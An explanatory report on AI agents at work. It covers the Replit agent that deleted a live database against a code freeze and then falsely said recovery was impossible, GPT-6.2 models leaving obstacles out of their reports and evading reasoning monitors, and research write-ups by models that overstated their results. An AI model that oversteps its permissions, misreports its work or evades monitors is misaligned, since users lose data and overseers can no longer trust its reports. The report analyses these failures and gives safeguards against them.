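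In the EU, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for damage that the directive covers. Warnings may still matter, because courts must consider how a company presented its product when they decide whether it was defective. The label that the AI Act requires on a reply doesn't correct false statements in it.

A note about the particular answer would help the customer more than a general warning. It could link to the policy the answer relies on and give the date of its last update, or say that the assistant found no policy on the subject. The software should write the note from its record of the search, so the model can't make up the source.

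### Getting through to a person

When only the company knows the answer, labeling a reply as AI-generated helps mainly if the customer can then ask an employee. Cursor's customers have had mixed success reaching one. In April 2025 Melanie Warrick, a founder of a health-care startup, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent the same canned reply several times about an error that never went away. Warrick stopped using the product.

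Users in *How to get a human reply*, a thread on Cursor's forum, say that replies now come from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant". One user had sent three requests in about ten days, and the assistant had answered and closed all three, even after the user directly asked for a person. In *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, someone advises asking explicitly for human review and warns that it "may take a few replies". The customer answers that several emails have brought only AI replies.

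Other customers did reach a person. In *Contact human support*, a reply confirms that a support team member is handling a customer's request, and another user says the AI will pass people on "if you push hard enough". A person won't always give a different answer from the AI's. In *How do I contact human support for Cursor?*, a customer asked for a human after the AI refused a refund, and was told that the company couldn't grant refunds outside its stated policy. Customers whose problems are solved quickly have little reason to post, so these threads can't show how often the transfer fails.

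Easy transfers add work for staff. If a company receives 1,000 support emails a day and its assistant finds a document that supports an answer to 900 of them, a person who spends six minutes on each of the other 100 will need ten hours a day. In practice it should take less, because a new fault produces many emails about the same problem. Once a person has dealt with the first few reports of unexplained logouts, they can add a short dated note to the assistant's documents, and the assistant can use it to answer the rest.

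The software should transfer the customer to a person when no document supports an answer or the customer asks for a person, so that the transfer doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It should also prevent the assistant from closing a request that is waiting for a person. Before launch, the deployer can test these safeguards with questions about rules it doesn't have, such as whether a laptop needs its own licence. It should count how many answers state an undocumented rule and how many messages a customer has to send before a person replies.

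## Replit's coding agent and its false report

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly said that the data could not be restored. Unlike Cursor's support assistant, which only answered questions, this agent could also change the system it was describing. Newer agents still give false or incomplete accounts of their work, so deployers need ways to find out what an agent did without asking it.

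### The deletion and the recovery

Replit sells a browser-based service for building apps by "vibe coding", in which the user describes what the app should do and an AI agent writes the code. Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for people who sell software by subscription, blogged on 12 July about trying the service, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

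Lemkin was in a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the production database, which holds the live app's data. The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin said the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean he started the rollback himself.

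Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. The Stack quotes a quick-start page that said a rollback also reverses database changes. The page referred to rolling back the "development environment", so a reader might have wondered whether this covered live data. But Replit originally used one database for both development and production, according to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. This also explains how an agent working on the code could delete the live data.

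The false answer caused further harm by delaying the recovery, as the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page notes. Users have little reason to test an assistant's false claim that nothing will work, whereas they usually discover a false claim that a command will work when they run it. A more trusting customer might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

### What the agent wrote about itself

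Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's description of its own behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent saying it "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked". There is much less evidence for these statements than for the deletion.

| Statement | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the production database | Lemkin and the agent | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
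| The agent had instructions not to make changes | Lemkin and the agent | The conversation would show them |
| The agent produced fake data and test results | Lemkin, according to press reports | The project's files and logs could confirm it |
| A rollback was impossible | The agent | False, since the rollback worked |
| The agent panicked | The agent | None |

An agent's explanation of its behaviour is generated text, like the rest of its output. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the model's input included evidence of the deleted database and his angry messages. An apology that mentions panic is a likely continuation of that input, because people often write that way after a serious mistake. The agent may have had no other information about why it had run the command.

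Anthropic's researchers found a simpler case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation didn't match its internal process. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model gave the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Inside the network, one path had estimated the sum while another computed the last digit.

Some reports called the agent's statement about the rollback a lie. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. Not knowing seems enough to explain it. Deleting a database is often permanent when there is no backup, so a model without information about Replit's rollback could easily guess that this deletion was too. The statement was still a hallucination, because the agent presented a guess as fact.

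### Why running the code doesn't correct the report

Running code exposes many invented functions, but it doesn't check the claims an agent makes in a report. If an agent writes "all 40 tests pass" without running them, the claim doesn't cause an error.

Even when the tests run and pass, the rest of the agent's report can be false. The agent in Yang and colleagues' collection that pushed its work to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests. Fake data can also make a broken program appear to work. A customer list will load normally whether the customers are real or invented, so someone has to check it against another record, such as payments.

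### What Replit changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit began separating development databases from production ones and improved its rollback system. It also started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code.

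Replit first announced the separate databases as a beta feature for new apps. They address the deletion most directly, since an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete customers' records. But they don't isolate the live data completely. According to Replit's current documentation, when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database also apply to the production one. If the agent has deleted a column of phone numbers in development, publishing the app could therefore delete the real phone numbers. Someone should check the list of structural changes for deletions before publishing.

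None of this would stop an agent from giving a false answer about recovery. A planning-only mode could produce a plan based on the same mistake. A summary of Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* mentions work on the material the agent can consult, which is closer to the cause of the false answer. Other deployers can have their software retrieve the recovery instructions whenever a user asks about lost data and show the original page alongside the agent's answer.

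### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to update prices from a spreadsheet, but the file is missing, so the agent uses last year's prices. If the agent then reports only "I updated the price table", that is true, but the user also needs to know about the missing file.

A newer model's reports about its own work aren't always more reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its coding work far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published that November, reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)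 includes a test called Blocker Deception.

The size of the change is less clear. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026), an article on the site Pickuma, cites a New Stack headline that Astra is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline doesn't state what Astra is being compared with. A deployer would also need the starting rate to judge the effect. If an agent meets an obstacle in 500 tasks a month, a rise from 1% to 2% means 5 more incomplete reports, while a rise from 20% to 40% means 100 more.

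In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports that early testers also complained that the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Deployers could add similar instructions to their own products, such as requiring every report to list the steps that failed, the steps the agent skipped and any substitutes it used. The agent should write "none" if there is nothing to list, because a blank could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the agent ignored the question.

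Instructions may work less well in some products, so deployers should test them on tasks with planted obstacles, such as a missing file or a search tool that returns nothing. A good result would not be conclusive, because a model that recognises a test may report obstacles more carefully there than in real use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

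### Research write-ups that overstated their results

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found similar omissions in longer tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

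On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The researchers put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and excluding gains that came from breaking the task's rules. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

The write-ups made both results look better. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which raises the top score by chance. Suppose a useless method leaves the average score at 60, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will average about 61.5. Someone who sees only that score will think the method works, but the average of all ten runs will be close to 60.

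Both models' records indicate that they recognised the problem. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

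GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but the record of its commands shows that it had searched the starting code for that name.

This was one difficult research task, so it can't show how often agents overstate what they have done in ordinary programming work. But the result matters to any company that uses agents to test products or compare designs. As Owen and Bye point out, having to check every result reduces the time the agent saves.

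### Evidence for each claim

A deployer can build much of the report from records the agent doesn't write. The software that runs the agent receives the output of every command, so it can attach that output to the report. This is safer than having the agent copy the output, because the agent could invent the copy too.

| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence the software should attach |
|---|---|
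| All the tests pass | Numbers of tests run, failed and skipped, from the testing program |
| The changes are in the pull request | A link to the pull request and the list of changed files |
| The customer records have moved | Counts of records in the old and new databases |
| The new method is better | Scores from every run, including runs of the old method |
| The data can't be restored | The backup system's list of saved copies and the result of a trial restore |

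If an agent reports that it moved every customer record, but the old database held 1,206 and the new one holds 1,187, the software can flag the missing 19 before anyone reads the report. It can also list the commands that failed and check whether the report includes each one. Agents often recover from a failed command by trying something else, so the list should leave out failures that the agent later fixed.

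The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. It should also be outside the project, because a Replit rollback also reverses the AI conversation, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. A user who rolls back without first saving a copy of the conversation could lose part of the evidence of what went wrong.

Reading the model's written reasoning can help explain an action, as it did in Epoch AI's experiment, but it isn't a substitute for the log. Mowshowitz notes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. A log of commands and their results is harder to misstate, provided the software writes it rather than the model.

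### Permissions, confirmation and backups

Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had permission to delete data. A deployer can enforce a freeze by giving the agent a database account that can read records but not change them. The database will then reject any deletion the agent attempts.

Models are getting better at staying within their instructions. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether models exceed their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the protections OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. One test can't cover every situation, though, so a read-only account is still a worthwhile precaution, and it is easy to set up.

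When a task requires the agent to change live data, the software should pause before any step that can't easily be undone, such as deleting records, and wait for a person to approve it. Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes first, but it could ignore him because nothing else enforced the rule. The approval request should show the exact command, the number of records it affects and the time of the last backup, all taken from the database and backup system. If the person sees only the agent's description, a command that deletes 1,206 customers might appear as "clean up old entries".

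These approval requests should be rare, because someone who approves 60 harmless steps a day will probably stop reading them. An agent can edit code on a separate branch without asking, since the team can discard the branch.

Backups allow recovery from mistakes that other safeguards don't prevent. The agent shouldn't have permission to delete them, because it could then destroy every version, as Replit's agent falsely claimed to have done. Files need backups too. The blogger Jack Vanlightly describes a case from the same period in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

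A backup restores only the data that existed when the system made it. If the last copy is from 1 p.m. and the agent deletes a shop's database at 3 p.m., the copy can't restore the two hours of customers' orders in between. A shop might save a copy every few minutes, while a team with a test app might need only one a day. Both should also practise restoring a copy to a separate database to check that the backup works and see how long recovery takes. Then nobody has to rely on the agent's answer to those questions during an emergency.
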